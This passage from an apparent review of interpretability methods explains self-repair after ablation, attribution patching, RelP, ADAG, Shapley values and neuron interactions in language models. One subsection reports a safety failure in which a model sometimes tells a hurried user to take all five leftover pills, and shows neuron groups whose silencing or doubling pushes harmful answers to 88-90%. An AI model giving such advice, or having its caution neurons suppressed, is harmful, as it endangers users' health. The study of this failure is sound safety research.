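The later neuron subtracts part of the core neuron's signal by the same rule at every dose. In the intact model, this works against the right answer. After the core neuron loses its signal, the later neuron supports the right answer, and after the signal is reversed, it does so strongly. Its effect changes because subtracting from a signal that points to the wrong answer favours the right one. The first and last columns alone might wrongly suggest that the neuron had changed its behaviour to compensate.

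### What they found in the four models

Llama-3-8B-Instruct has one core neuron for this task, while Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B have two each. Reversing them reduced the models' margins by 52.7% to 56.6%, which Ahmad and colleagues describe as the core's share of the total effect. This is a generous measure, because replacing the whole statement with its partner would flip the verdict and so reduce the margin by 200%, not 100%. Measured against that, the core neurons account for a little over a quarter of the effect, which is still a large share for one or two neurons.

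Of the 81 later directions that the core could reach, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. Forty-nine of the 68 were MLP neurons, and nearly all the rest were directions written by attention heads. The weight alignment described earlier partly predicts the size of these gains.

The size of the response differed greatly between models. In Gemma, the contribution of one neuron that promotes the word "wrong", summed over both statements of a pair, went from −2.1 in the intact model to +1.1 with the core reversed. Overriding this neuron while the core was reversed reduced the model's remaining margin on true statements by 31%. The strongest opposing neuron in Llama went only from −0.10 to about +0.04. Versions of the models without instruction tuning showed the same pattern in the same components, so instruction tuning did not create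 it.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions had an R² (1 is perfect) of 0.65 in Mistral, 0.80 in Gemma and 0.90 to 0.91 in the other two models.

This second step is more informative than the fit, because the design partly guarantees that the first three points line up. If a later neuron depends only on the core, both statements give it the same input at dose 0, so replacing its activation with the partner's value changes nothing and its contribution is zero. At dose −1 the two statements have exchanged core values, so its contribution is the opposite of the normal one, as long as its effect on the verdict stays the same. Such a neuron's three points therefore lie on a line however it responds at doses in between.

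The half doses can reveal whether a neuron switches on abruptly. Suppose the later neuron is active only when the core neuron from the earlier table exceeds 4.5. At +1 the core neuron's values are 5 and 1, so the later neuron is active for only one of the two statements. At +½ the values are 4 and 2, so it is active for neither and contributes nothing, whereas a linear response would give half the normal contribution. Most of the real components did not behave like this, which is fairly good evidence against abrupt switching in the components tested.

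The test is weaker evidence for a straight line. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the responses at half doses with about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a curve through the three fitted points had about a sixth. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the test shows the response is smooth but doesn't establish that it is linear. The difference may not matter much to an engineer, since adding a curve barely changed the estimated gains.

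### How much of self-repair this explains

Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Qwen alone has 6,310 such directions, of which they tested 22, including 6 that the core could not reach. Their selection excluded components that affect the verdict without any obvious link to such words. They say the ratio of 52 opposing to 16 reinforcing directions is specific to this selection.

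The opposing components also made up for little of the lost margin, which the researchers estimated at 6% to 11% in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and less in Llama. McGrath and colleagues had found compensation of about 70% after removing whole layers in the middle of their model. The two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models, tasks and interventions, but it would still be premature to say that the law accounts for most of the compensation seen in earlier studies.

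Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on a different task, using sentences in which GPT-2 small has to name the right person. The core was a pair of attention heads, and the later components were the ten heads in the published circuit for this task that the core could affect. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative gains. The largest gain in magnitude was −0.89, for a head already known to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict, and the next largest was −0.13.

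Of the other three heads, two barely responded. The third had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also fixed the strong suppressing head at its partner's value. They conclude that the third head had received the core's signal largely through the suppressing head. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the exception, so it should be tested on other circuits.

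The law also holds only over a limited range. Beyond full reversal, the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines. Standard ablations often fall outside this range. Mean ablation of one of the two core heads in GPT-2 small did so on 40% of the prompt pairs.

The studies seem to disagree about normalisation. Rushing and Nanda put its contribution at around 30%, while Ahmad and colleagues find that it explains at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, which covered one neuron in each of three models. Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers changed the network. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, whereas reversing a neuron replaces one value with another and may even make the stream grow. Many of these components also went from a negative contribution to a positive one, which a change of scale can't cause.

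Ahmad and colleagues say that their result on normalisation does not apply to deletions. Nearly all the earlier evidence for self-repair comes from deletions, so their claim of a single explanation is too broad. A fixed opposing response and a change of scale can both occur after the same ablation, and Rushing and Nanda have shown a case in which only the change of scale was possible.

Variation in dose might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. In resample ablation, the replacement comes from a random text, so the dose is random too, and later components should respond by different amounts. This is hard to test on their data because a dose requires a pair of inputs with opposite answers, and ordinary text doesn't come in such pairs.

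The study also does not rule out real switches elsewhere, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. A component that has almost no effect in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation would be a counterexample. The backup heads that Rushing and Nanda describe would be natural places to look for one. The preprint is very recent, and Ahmad and colleagues plan to release their code only with the final version.

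### What a single-neuron ablation can show

A large effect from removing a neuron is good evidence that the model relied on it for that prompt, provided the ablation did not push the network into a state it never normally reaches. A small effect is much weaker evidence that the neuron was unimportant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network is more likely to compensate for the loss of its more important components. If so, ablation systematically underestimates the importance of those components.

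Rushing and Nanda are less worried about self-repair in circuit discovery, which only has to decide whether each component belongs in the circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head whose measured effect is 70% too small will often still stand out. Components near the borderline may be misclassified, especially if self-repair reduces some components' measured effects more than others'. The argument is less reassuring when the goal is to predict how much the output will change.

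Some precautions take little work. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed during the experiment. Where prompts come in pairs, an experimenter can calculate the dose of a planned ablation from the neuron's activations, or try several doses and check whether the response is smooth. Recording the contributions of later neurons before and after the ablation takes more work, but it reveals compensation that can't be seen from the output alone.

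A neuron's score depends on what else has been removed from the model when it is tested. The invented neuron with a gain of −2 contributes −1.5 in the intact model, so an engineer who tested it there would judge it harmful and might remove it. If the engineer had removed the core's signal first, the same test would have given +0.5, and the neuron would have seemed useful.

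## Tracing influence from one neuron to another

Ahmad and colleagues could measure how later components respond because they had already narrowed the search to one or two core neurons and 81 later directions. An engineer who starts with only a model's wrong answer first has to find which neurons affect that answer and which affect one another.

### Patching one neuron and recording another

The most direct method is to patch the source neuron and record the target neuron as well as the output:

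effect on b of patching a = b's activation with a patched − b's activation in the normal run

If b's activation is 2.5 in the normal run and 1.1 after the patch, the effect is −1.4. This is a total effect, because the change can reach b by any route.

One run gives the effect on every later neuron, since the program computes them all anyway. Llama-3.1-8B has 9.2 million combinations of neuron and position on a twenty-token prompt, so patching each one would take a little over a day at a hundred runs a second. That might be acceptable for one prompt, but the time grows with the number of prompts, their length and the size of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations on a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

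Total effects also don't show how the change got from a to b. Path patching, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, describe as an extension of patching to paths of several steps, isolates one route by holding the others fixed. For the direct route from a to b, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt and on a second prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run the normal prompt again with a set to its value from the second prompt and every neuron between a and b held at its normal value. Record b.
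3. Run the normal prompt once more, changing only b, to the value recorded in step 2. Measure the output.

Step 2 measures the direct effect of a on b, and step 3 measures how much that one connection affects the output. In the earlier example of neurons a, b and c, raising a by 1 changes c by 0.5 if b is free to respond, and by 2 if the experimenter holds b fixed.

Step 3 requires a separate run for every connection. If each neuron is counted once per position, the same twenty-token prompt has 42 trillion pairs of neurons, and testing them all at a hundred runs a second would take about 13,000 years. Leaving out pairs in which neither neuron can affect the other, such as two neurons in the same layer, would not shorten this enough to make it practical.

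### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. Let m(h) be the outcome, for example a logit difference, as a function of one neuron's activation h, with the rest of the model computing as usual. Patching changes h to h′. A Taylor series, which expresses a smooth function through its slopes at one point, gives

m(h′) − m(h) = (h′ − h) × m′(h) + ½(h′ − h)² × m″(h) + …

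where m′(h) is the gradient at the normal activation and m″(h) is the rate at which that gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

estimated effect = change in activation × gradient

If a neuron's activation is 3 on the normal prompt and 0.2 on the other, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimate is (0.2 − 3) × 0.4 = −1.12.

This method takes less computation because it uses backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. Backpropagation works backwards from the output and finds the gradients for all neurons in one pass, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every neuron's effect on the output. To estimate effects on neuron b, the experimenter starts the backward pass at b. Estimating all the connections among a thousand neurons then takes about a thousand backward passes, compared with roughly half a million runs for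 path patching.

Kramár and colleagues suggest using these estimates to draw up a shortlist of neurons, then patching each one to check its effect. Patching exposes neurons that don't belong on the list, but it can't recover neurons that the estimates missed. They tested the method on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts such as one that asks which country Barcelona is in and another that asks the same about Beijing. The method found the most important neurons with less computation than the other fast methods they compared. It was only somewhat less effective when the second prompt was an unrelated text.

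### Where the estimate fails

A gradient describes the response to a very small change, but patching often makes a large one. Suppose b = ReLU(0.5a − 2). Raising a from 3 to 7 raises b from 0 to 1.5, but at a = 3 neuron b is below its threshold, so the gradient and the estimated change in b are both zero. Lowering a from 7 to 3 reduces b by 1.5, but the gradient at a = 7 is 0.5, so the estimated change is −2. The size of the error depends on which prompt the experimenter starts from.

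Attention heads have the same problem, known as saturation. A head that gives 99.9% of its attention to one token barely responds to a small change in its scores, even if another prompt would move its attention elsewhere. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many such missed effects among the vectors that heads use to compute their scores. Their correction recomputes the attention shares exactly and uses gradients only to estimate the later effects.

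Gradient estimates can also miss a neuron when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of +5 on the outcome and an indirect effect of −4.5, for a total of +0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. This makes it unlikely that the effects will cancel in every pass.

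They report the direct effects of three neurons that this correction rescued. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Because the correction uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a neuron supports or opposes an answer, which is a drawback for anyone planning a repair.

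The error also tends to grow with the size of the change, because attribution patching drops the terms that contain the square and higher powers of the change. The estimates are therefore usually better for single neurons than for whole layers, since each neuron usually changes the residual stream only a little. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which GPT-2 Large has to complete a sentence with the right name. The estimates were practically useless for the outputs of MLP blocks, where their correlation with the real patching results was 0.006.

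### Integrated gradients

One remedy is to measure the gradient at several points between the two activations and average the results. This is the idea of integrated gradients:

effect = change in activation × average gradient along the way

In the ReLU example, with a rising from 3 to 7, we can measure the gradient at ten evenly spaced points from 3.4 to 7. It is zero at the first two and 0.5 at the other eight, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The true effect is 1.5, and using more points would bring the estimate closer.

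The method was designed for a network's inputs, and researchers have adapted it to neurons in several ways. Arora and colleagues mainly use a version that changes the internal activation while keeping the prompt fixed. Another version gradually changes the whole input from one prompt to the other. This changes the other neurons too, so the two versions can give different scores. Using ten points requires ten backward passes, and the estimates can still be imprecise in deep models.

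### RelP

RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass. It leaves the model's forward computation alone but treats the nonlinear operations as simple multiplications when it computes the gradient:

| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the scale at its value on this prompt |
| Attention | Hold the attention shares fixed |
| Swish(z) = z × σ(z) | Hold σ(z) fixed |
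| Product of a gated neuron's two readings | Halve the gradient |

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Holding σ(z) fixed replaces the slope of Swish at z with the average slope between 0 and z. At z = −1, the slope is 0.07 and the average slope is 0.27. RelP therefore gets some of the benefit of integrated gradients without measuring anything at intermediate points.

The halving prevents double counting. If a neuron's two readings are 3 and 2, their product is 6. The gradient with respect to the first reading is 2, so that reading's score is 3 × 2 = 6. The second reading's score is also 2 × 3 = 6, so the scores add up to 12, twice the product. Halving the gradients reduces each score to 3, and the total to 6. Arora and colleagues prove that this rule makes the scores at each layer add up to the quantity being explained. Without the rule, the total would double at every gated block on a route.

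For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP raised the correlation with real patching from 0.006 to 0.956. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues saw improvements across several model families, although the gains were smaller for attention outputs. These comparisons are for whole blocks at each position, so they don't show how well RelP estimates the effect of one neuron on another.

RelP also misses any influence that passes through the quantities it holds fixed. It leaves out the effect of neurons that switch off attention heads, and it should give a score near zero to an entropy neuron, which acts through the normalisation scale. If a later neuron's gate is closed on the normal prompt, σ(z) is close to zero, so RelP would miss the effect of a patch that opens the gate, much as the plain gradient misses the ReLU neuron below its threshold.

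### From neurons to connections

Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual MLP neurons and to the connections between them. If a is the source and b the target,

edge from a to b = a's activation × gradient of b with respect to a

The edge from a to b is the part of b's activation that RelP attributes to a. It is measured relative to zero activation in a, so it doesn't require a second prompt. Suppose a has an activation of 3 and connects to b with a weight of 0.5, and the rest of the residual stream adds 1 to b's input. The edge is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If b uses ReLU, its activation is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, so a accounts for 60% of it.

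An edge can be strong even if b has no influence on the answer. To find the connections that matter, Arora and colleagues multiply a's share of b by b's own score for the output:

flow from a through b = (edge from a to b / b's activation) × b's score

If b contributes 0.8 to the logit difference, the flow is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If b contributes −0.8, the flow is −0.48, so a's effect through b counts against the right answer. Dividing by b's activation also gives the flow the correct sign when b is a gated neuron with a negative activation.

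Without restrictions, the gradient of b with respect to a includes the routes through all the neurons in between, so the edge measures a total effect. To get the direct effect, Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at the MLP blocks between a and b. It can then travel only along the residual stream and through attention heads whose shares are fixed. In the example of a, b and c, the gradient of c with respect to a is 0.5 without stopping the gradient at the MLP blocks and 2 with it stopped there.

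A graph whose edges represent total effects counts indirect influence more than once. The influence that a has on c through b is included in the edge from a to c, but it already appears in the edges from a to b and from b to c. This may be why the version that uses direct effects did better in the tests.

### Testing circuits on verb agreement

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". Arora and colleagues paired each sentence with a version in which the subject changed from plural to singular or the reverse. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to score the neurons and 40 other pairs to test the result.

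They formed circuits from the highest-scoring neurons and tested them by mean ablation, with two measures based on the logit difference m:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If it is 4.6 with only the circuit intact and 1.4 with only the circuit ablated, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9 and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

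The second measure, completeness, detects substitutes outside the circuit. In the maximum network, a circuit containing only *a* would have a perfect faithfulness of 1. Its completeness would also be 1, the worst possible score, because *b* can still produce the whole output without *a*.

The circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier came from RelP and had nearly perfect scores on both measures. "Everything" in the two formulas means the MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept running throughout. The 200 neurons are therefore only part of the mechanism, which also has to carry the subject's number to the position where the verb belongs.

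The neurons' labels fit the task reasonably well. In a larger circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, neuron 4140 in layer 17 has a high score at the subject and at the preposition after it. This neuron is most active on plural nouns, in English and other languages. At the last word before the verb, the highest-scoring neurons are mostly in the last few layers. One of them, neuron 10537 in layer 29, is most active just before forms of "be".

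The choice of coordinates made a larger difference than the choice of attribution method. The hundredfold advantage of hidden coordinates over output coordinates appeared even with integrated gradients. With that method, circuits made of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, the usual method for learning features. RelP eliminated this difference. The autoencoders had eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Unlike neurons, they introduce error when reconstructing activations, which Arora and colleagues allowed into the circuits as an extra node. The results were similar in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

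Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a much smaller model, Pythia-70M. About 100 learned features accounted for most of its verb agreement, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. Arora and colleagues say that earlier comparisons used output coordinates as their neurons, which would explain much of the difference. They also suggest that the gated neurons of newer models may be more specialised. Pythia's neurons aren't gated, so both results could be right.

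### How good the connections are

The evidence for the connections between neurons is weaker. Arora and colleagues took the thousand highest-scoring neurons, ranked the edges between them by flow and kept the strongest. RelP with the gradient stopped at intermediate blocks did better than both integrated gradients and RelP without the stops. The version with stops reached more than 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges.

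They describe this as 10% of the candidate edges, but they also count up to 500,000 candidates, which would make it 20%. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, and influence within one pass runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so 20% is the better figure. The 10% figure would require counting every pair in both directions. Either way, the circuit averages at least a hundred outgoing edges per neuron, so it has many connections even if the important neurons are few.

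The test also ablates whole neurons rather than individual connections. A neuron leaves the circuit, and is then ablated, when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. If two neurons stay in the circuit, the edge between them could have the wrong strength, or even the wrong sign, without changing the result. Path patching a random sample of edges would be a more direct test. With 100 edges and 40 prompts, this would take only a few thousand runs.

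On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which does remove connections, RelP performed about as well as ordinary attribution patching. For Llama-3.1-8B, both had an average error of 0.08, where 0 means that circuits of every size reproduce the full model's behaviour. The benchmark's components are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the results don't show how accurate the edges between neurons are. But they suggest that RelP's large advantage in GPT-2 is not universal.

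### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Earlier researchers had used learned features to trace how a Claude model answers this question. Arora and colleagues used neurons to trace how the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B answers it.

They computed each neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits and kept those that contributed at least 0.5%. This left 257 neurons, not counting 12 that they had excluded by hand from all their circuits. With the help of automatically generated descriptions, they then picked 23 neurons with a meaning that seemed relevant, and sorted them into six groups:

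| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| State | 6 |
| Capital | 6 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

The labels are approximate. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the neurons that promote "Austin" promotes words ending in "un".

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations of all the neurons in a group by a common factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's label. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. They chose the factor separately for each of the six groups, and a factor of −4 reverses a neuron's normal activation and makes it four times as large, so these results are better evidence of what the groups can do than of what they normally do.

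A milder experiment scaled a single neuron from the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, by factors from 0 to 2. For most of the 50 questions tested, all of the same kind, this was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

These experiments measured the model's answers. They didn't record whether the Texas neurons became less active when the Dallas neurons were suppressed, which is what an arrow from Dallas to Texas implies. With two neurons in each group, an experimenter could check this in a few runs.

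### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Picking 23 neurons out of 257 by hand is slow, and another researcher might have picked different ones. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, automates this work. It traces circuits with RelP, sorts their neurons into groups and writes a description of each group. The tracing is fast enough for large datasets. Tracing 10,000 addition problems took about six hours on four graphics processors.

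ADAG gives each neuron a profile with two parts. The first lists how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token of the prompt, and the second lists how much the neuron contributes to each of the highest logits. The program compares two neurons on both parts and combines the two similarities:

similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

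with negative values counted as zero. If both similarities are 0.9, the result is 0.9. If they are 0.9 and 0.1 it is only 0.18, and if the second is negative it is zero. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions therefore usually end up in different groups. When the researchers sorted the neurons for the capital-city questions into 64 groups, practically no pair within a group had entirely opposite effects. With k-means, a standard clustering method, 10.3% of pairs did. The researchers still have to choose the number of groups.

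Language models then propose descriptions. A second model predicts the profile from each description alone, and ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values. On the Dallas circuit, the average correlation for input descriptions was 0.77, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's descriptions. For output descriptions it was 0.81, and the expert's scored 0.65. The comparison is biased towards the language model, because ADAG chose each description from 20 attempts using the same correlation score.

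The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Of the 25 groups that the researchers silenced on this prompt, only the one that promotes the first tokens of capital cities changed the top answer. Without it, the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Silencing the group for Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" next at 22.1%. Silencing most of the other groups made almost no difference, which could mean that they are unimportant or that other neurons made up for them.

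A repair that corrects a model's answer to one question can make the right answer to another less likely. On a question whose right answer is Atlanta, silencing a group labelled "state name bias" raised the probability of "Atlanta" to 43.6% and lowered that of "Georgia" to 34.0%. Silencing any other group left "Georgia" ahead. On the question about California, silencing the "state name bias" group left "Sacramento" at 74.2%, while silencing most other groups left it at 93% or 94%. Much of the difference went to "Los", presumably the start of "Los Angeles".

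### Finding neurons behind a jailbreak

Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to study a safety failure. A user in a hurry asks which of five leftover pills to take, and the model sometimes recommends taking them all. The researchers traced circuits for about 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then silenced or doubled each group on the original prompt and had another language model judge 50 answers. For five groups, the table gives the share of harmful answers and the correlation, across the prompt variants, between the group's score and the frequency of harmful answers.

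| Group | Correlation | Silenced | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | – | 28% | 28% |
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups had the effects their correlations suggest. The first responds to "pills" and appears to make the model cautious, since silencing its 13 neurons raised the share of harmful answers to 88%. The second responds to "ridiculous" in the user's complaint, and doubling the group's activity had a similar effect. Some interventions also damaged the answers more generally. With the first group silenced, 21% of answers were incoherent, compared with 5% for the unmodified model.

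The other three groups did not behave as expected. Silencing the "medication safety deflection" group eliminated the harmful answers, although the group was more prominent on prompts with fewer of them, which suggested that silencing it would make them more common. Silencing the "urgent medication reminders" group, which the researchers think is involved in following instructions generally, also eliminated them. For the last group, harmful answers became more common whether the researchers silenced it or doubled it. A group's label and its correlation with a fault were therefore not enough to predict whether changing the group would make the fault more or less common.

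### Learning which components to keep

RelP scores each neuron while the rest of the model is intact. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, take a different approach and train the scores. At each training step, the program draws a random budget k, the number of components it may keep. It turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, then mixes two activations for every component:

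new activation = weight × computed activation + (1 − weight) × activation on the other prompt

If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2 and the budget is 1.5, their weights are 0.88, 0.5 and 0.12. The program measures how well the altered model reproduces the original answer and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. After a few thousand steps, components can be added to a circuit in order of their scores.

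Because the budget is often small, the method evaluates components while many others are largely missing. This should help with pairs that single removals miss, like the one in the maximum network. When the budget covers only one of the two neurons, it is worthwhile to keep that one fully and drop the other.

Arora, Acharya and their co-authors report that the method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. The score is the average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, and a circuit that reproduces the full model exactly has a faithfulness of 1. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits separate the right answer from the wrong one more than five times as strongly as the model does. The training evidently leaves out components that oppose the right answer. Finding those components is useful, but the resulting circuits do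 not faithfully copy the model's behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and add a second measure, on which the method also does well, that records only whether the right answer still beats the wrong one.

They also applied it to individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. This took 5,000 training steps, whereas RelP needs one backward pass for each prompt. When applied to individual neurons, their method ranks them but doesn't estimate the connections between them.

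## Measuring joint effects and finding groups of neurons that work together

The circuit that Arora and colleagues traced for verb agreement has about 100,000 edges. Even if every edge were exact, an engineer could not use them to predict what happens when two neurons change together, because an edge describes one neuron's effect while the others stay as they are. Take two small networks in which neurons a and b, each with an activation of 1, feed a neuron c:

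| | Value of c | Edge from a | Edge from b | Drop without a | Drop without b | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = a + b − 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c = ReLU(a + b − 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The edges (activation times gradient) are the same in both networks. In the first, the drops from removing each neuron alone add up to the drop from removing both. In the second, removing either neuron silences c, so the interaction is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5. An experimenter has to remove the neurons together to tell the networks apart.

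### The Shapley value of a neuron

Game theory has an old method for averaging over combinations. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a reward among players who earned it together, and Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to neurons. Let V(S) be the model's performance when only the neurons in the set S work normally. In a model with n neurons, the Shapley value of neuron i is

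φᵢ = (1/n) × sum over all sets S without i of [V(S plus i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets that have the same size as S. The same number comes from switching the neurons on one at a time in a random order, noting how much performance rises when i joins, and averaging over all possible orders.

The values of all the neurons add up to the performance that the neurons produce together. Interchangeable neurons get equal values, and a neuron that never makes a difference gets zero. For the three toy networks from the first section, the calculation is short:

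| Output | Gain when a joins first | Gain when a joins second | Shapley value of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a × b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Shapley values improve on removing one neuron at a time, which gave both neurons in the maximum network a score of zero. But they give the maximum and product networks identical scores, even though silencing a stops the output in the product network and has no effect in the maximum network. Each neuron's score includes half of the interaction, which can't be recovered from the scores alone.

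### What Neuron Shapley found

Ghorbani and Zou worked with image classifiers, not generative models. Their largest, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters (called units here). The number of possible subsets has more than 5,000 digits, so they estimated the values by sampling. Starting with the full network, they went through filters in random order, replacing each with its average output and recording the drop in accuracy.

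One complete order takes 17,216 measurements, so they added two shortcuts. They stopped each order once accuracy was close to zero, since further removals could hardly lower it. They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the second shortcut cut the samples needed for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000, and the ranking barely changed.

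Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for the filters that matter most for individual classes, such as zebras. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class hurt recognition of that class more than removing the filters that had mattered most when removed one at a time, as one would expect if some filters can substitute for others.

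Filters with negative values lower performance on average, so removing them may improve a network. Removing such filters from a gender classifier for faces raised its accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou removed 16 filters that helped an attacker fool Inception-v3 with tiny changes to an image. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that a new attack designed for the altered network would still work. Pruning Stable Diffusion to remove memorised images had the same weakness, as it worked only for the inputs that the engineers had used.

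Language models require much more computation. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, so at a hundred runs a second, one random order without shortcuts would take over an hour for a single prompt, and a usable estimate needs many such orders.

### Giving the interaction its own number

An interaction index scores pairs instead of single neurons. For a given set S of other active neurons, it starts from

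V(S plus a and b) − V(S plus a) − V(S plus b) + V(S)

If S contains all the other neurons, this is the formula from the first section with the sign reversed, so the maximum gives −1 and the product gives +1. The Shapley interaction index, which *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) credits to Grabisch and Roubens, averages this quantity over all sets S, giving each set size the same total weight.

Averaging can hide an interaction here too. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) uses the example of a majority vote. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three neurons are on, and 0 otherwise. With the third neuron off, the other two are both necessary, and the formula gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. With the third on, either of the other two is enough, and the formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The average is zero for every pair, even though no neuron can make the output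 1 by itself.

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose an index that gives more weight to small sets:

index of a and b = (2/n) × sum over all sets S without a and b of [the quantity above] / C(n − 1, |S|)

For the majority vote, it gives each pair a value of 2/3 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/3. The three values add up to 1, the whole output. Pair values in the Shapley interaction index don't generally add up to the output, a drawback that *Faith-Shap* (2022) also points out. For a small group of neurons, listing the effect of every subset is probably better than averaging.

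In language models, researchers have mostly applied these ideas to attention heads. *ProxySPEX* (2025) ablated subsets of the heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the model's accuracy on history questions to estimate interactions within and between layers. Modelling interactions may be unnecessary if the goal is only to find the important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) did not model interactions, and needed 300 runs to find five heads whose removal hurt arithmetic about as much as removing the five that ProxySPEX found in 500. However, ProxySPEX normally uses 5,000 runs, and in this comparison it searched only 96 of the model's 1,024 heads.

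The sign of an interaction is easy to misread. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated a set of heads and a set of MLP neurons, separately and together. In the medical model AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was about 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which the study describes as redundancy. But when two components are backups for each other, as in the maximum network, the joint effect is larger than the sum. A smaller joint effect would occur if the heads supplied information to the neurons, because removing either set would break the same chain. The study did not repeat the measurement, and the interactions in its other models were too small to interpret.

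### Finding groups across ten million prompts

All these methods need a shortlist of neurons to be affordable. To build one without choosing a task first, Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that tend to matter on the same prompts. They used ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million chosen to cover particular behaviours. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every neuron by gradient attribution:

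score = |activation × gradient of the log probability of the model's top token|

They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 per prompt. They left out the last two layers, where the scores were spread over more neurons.

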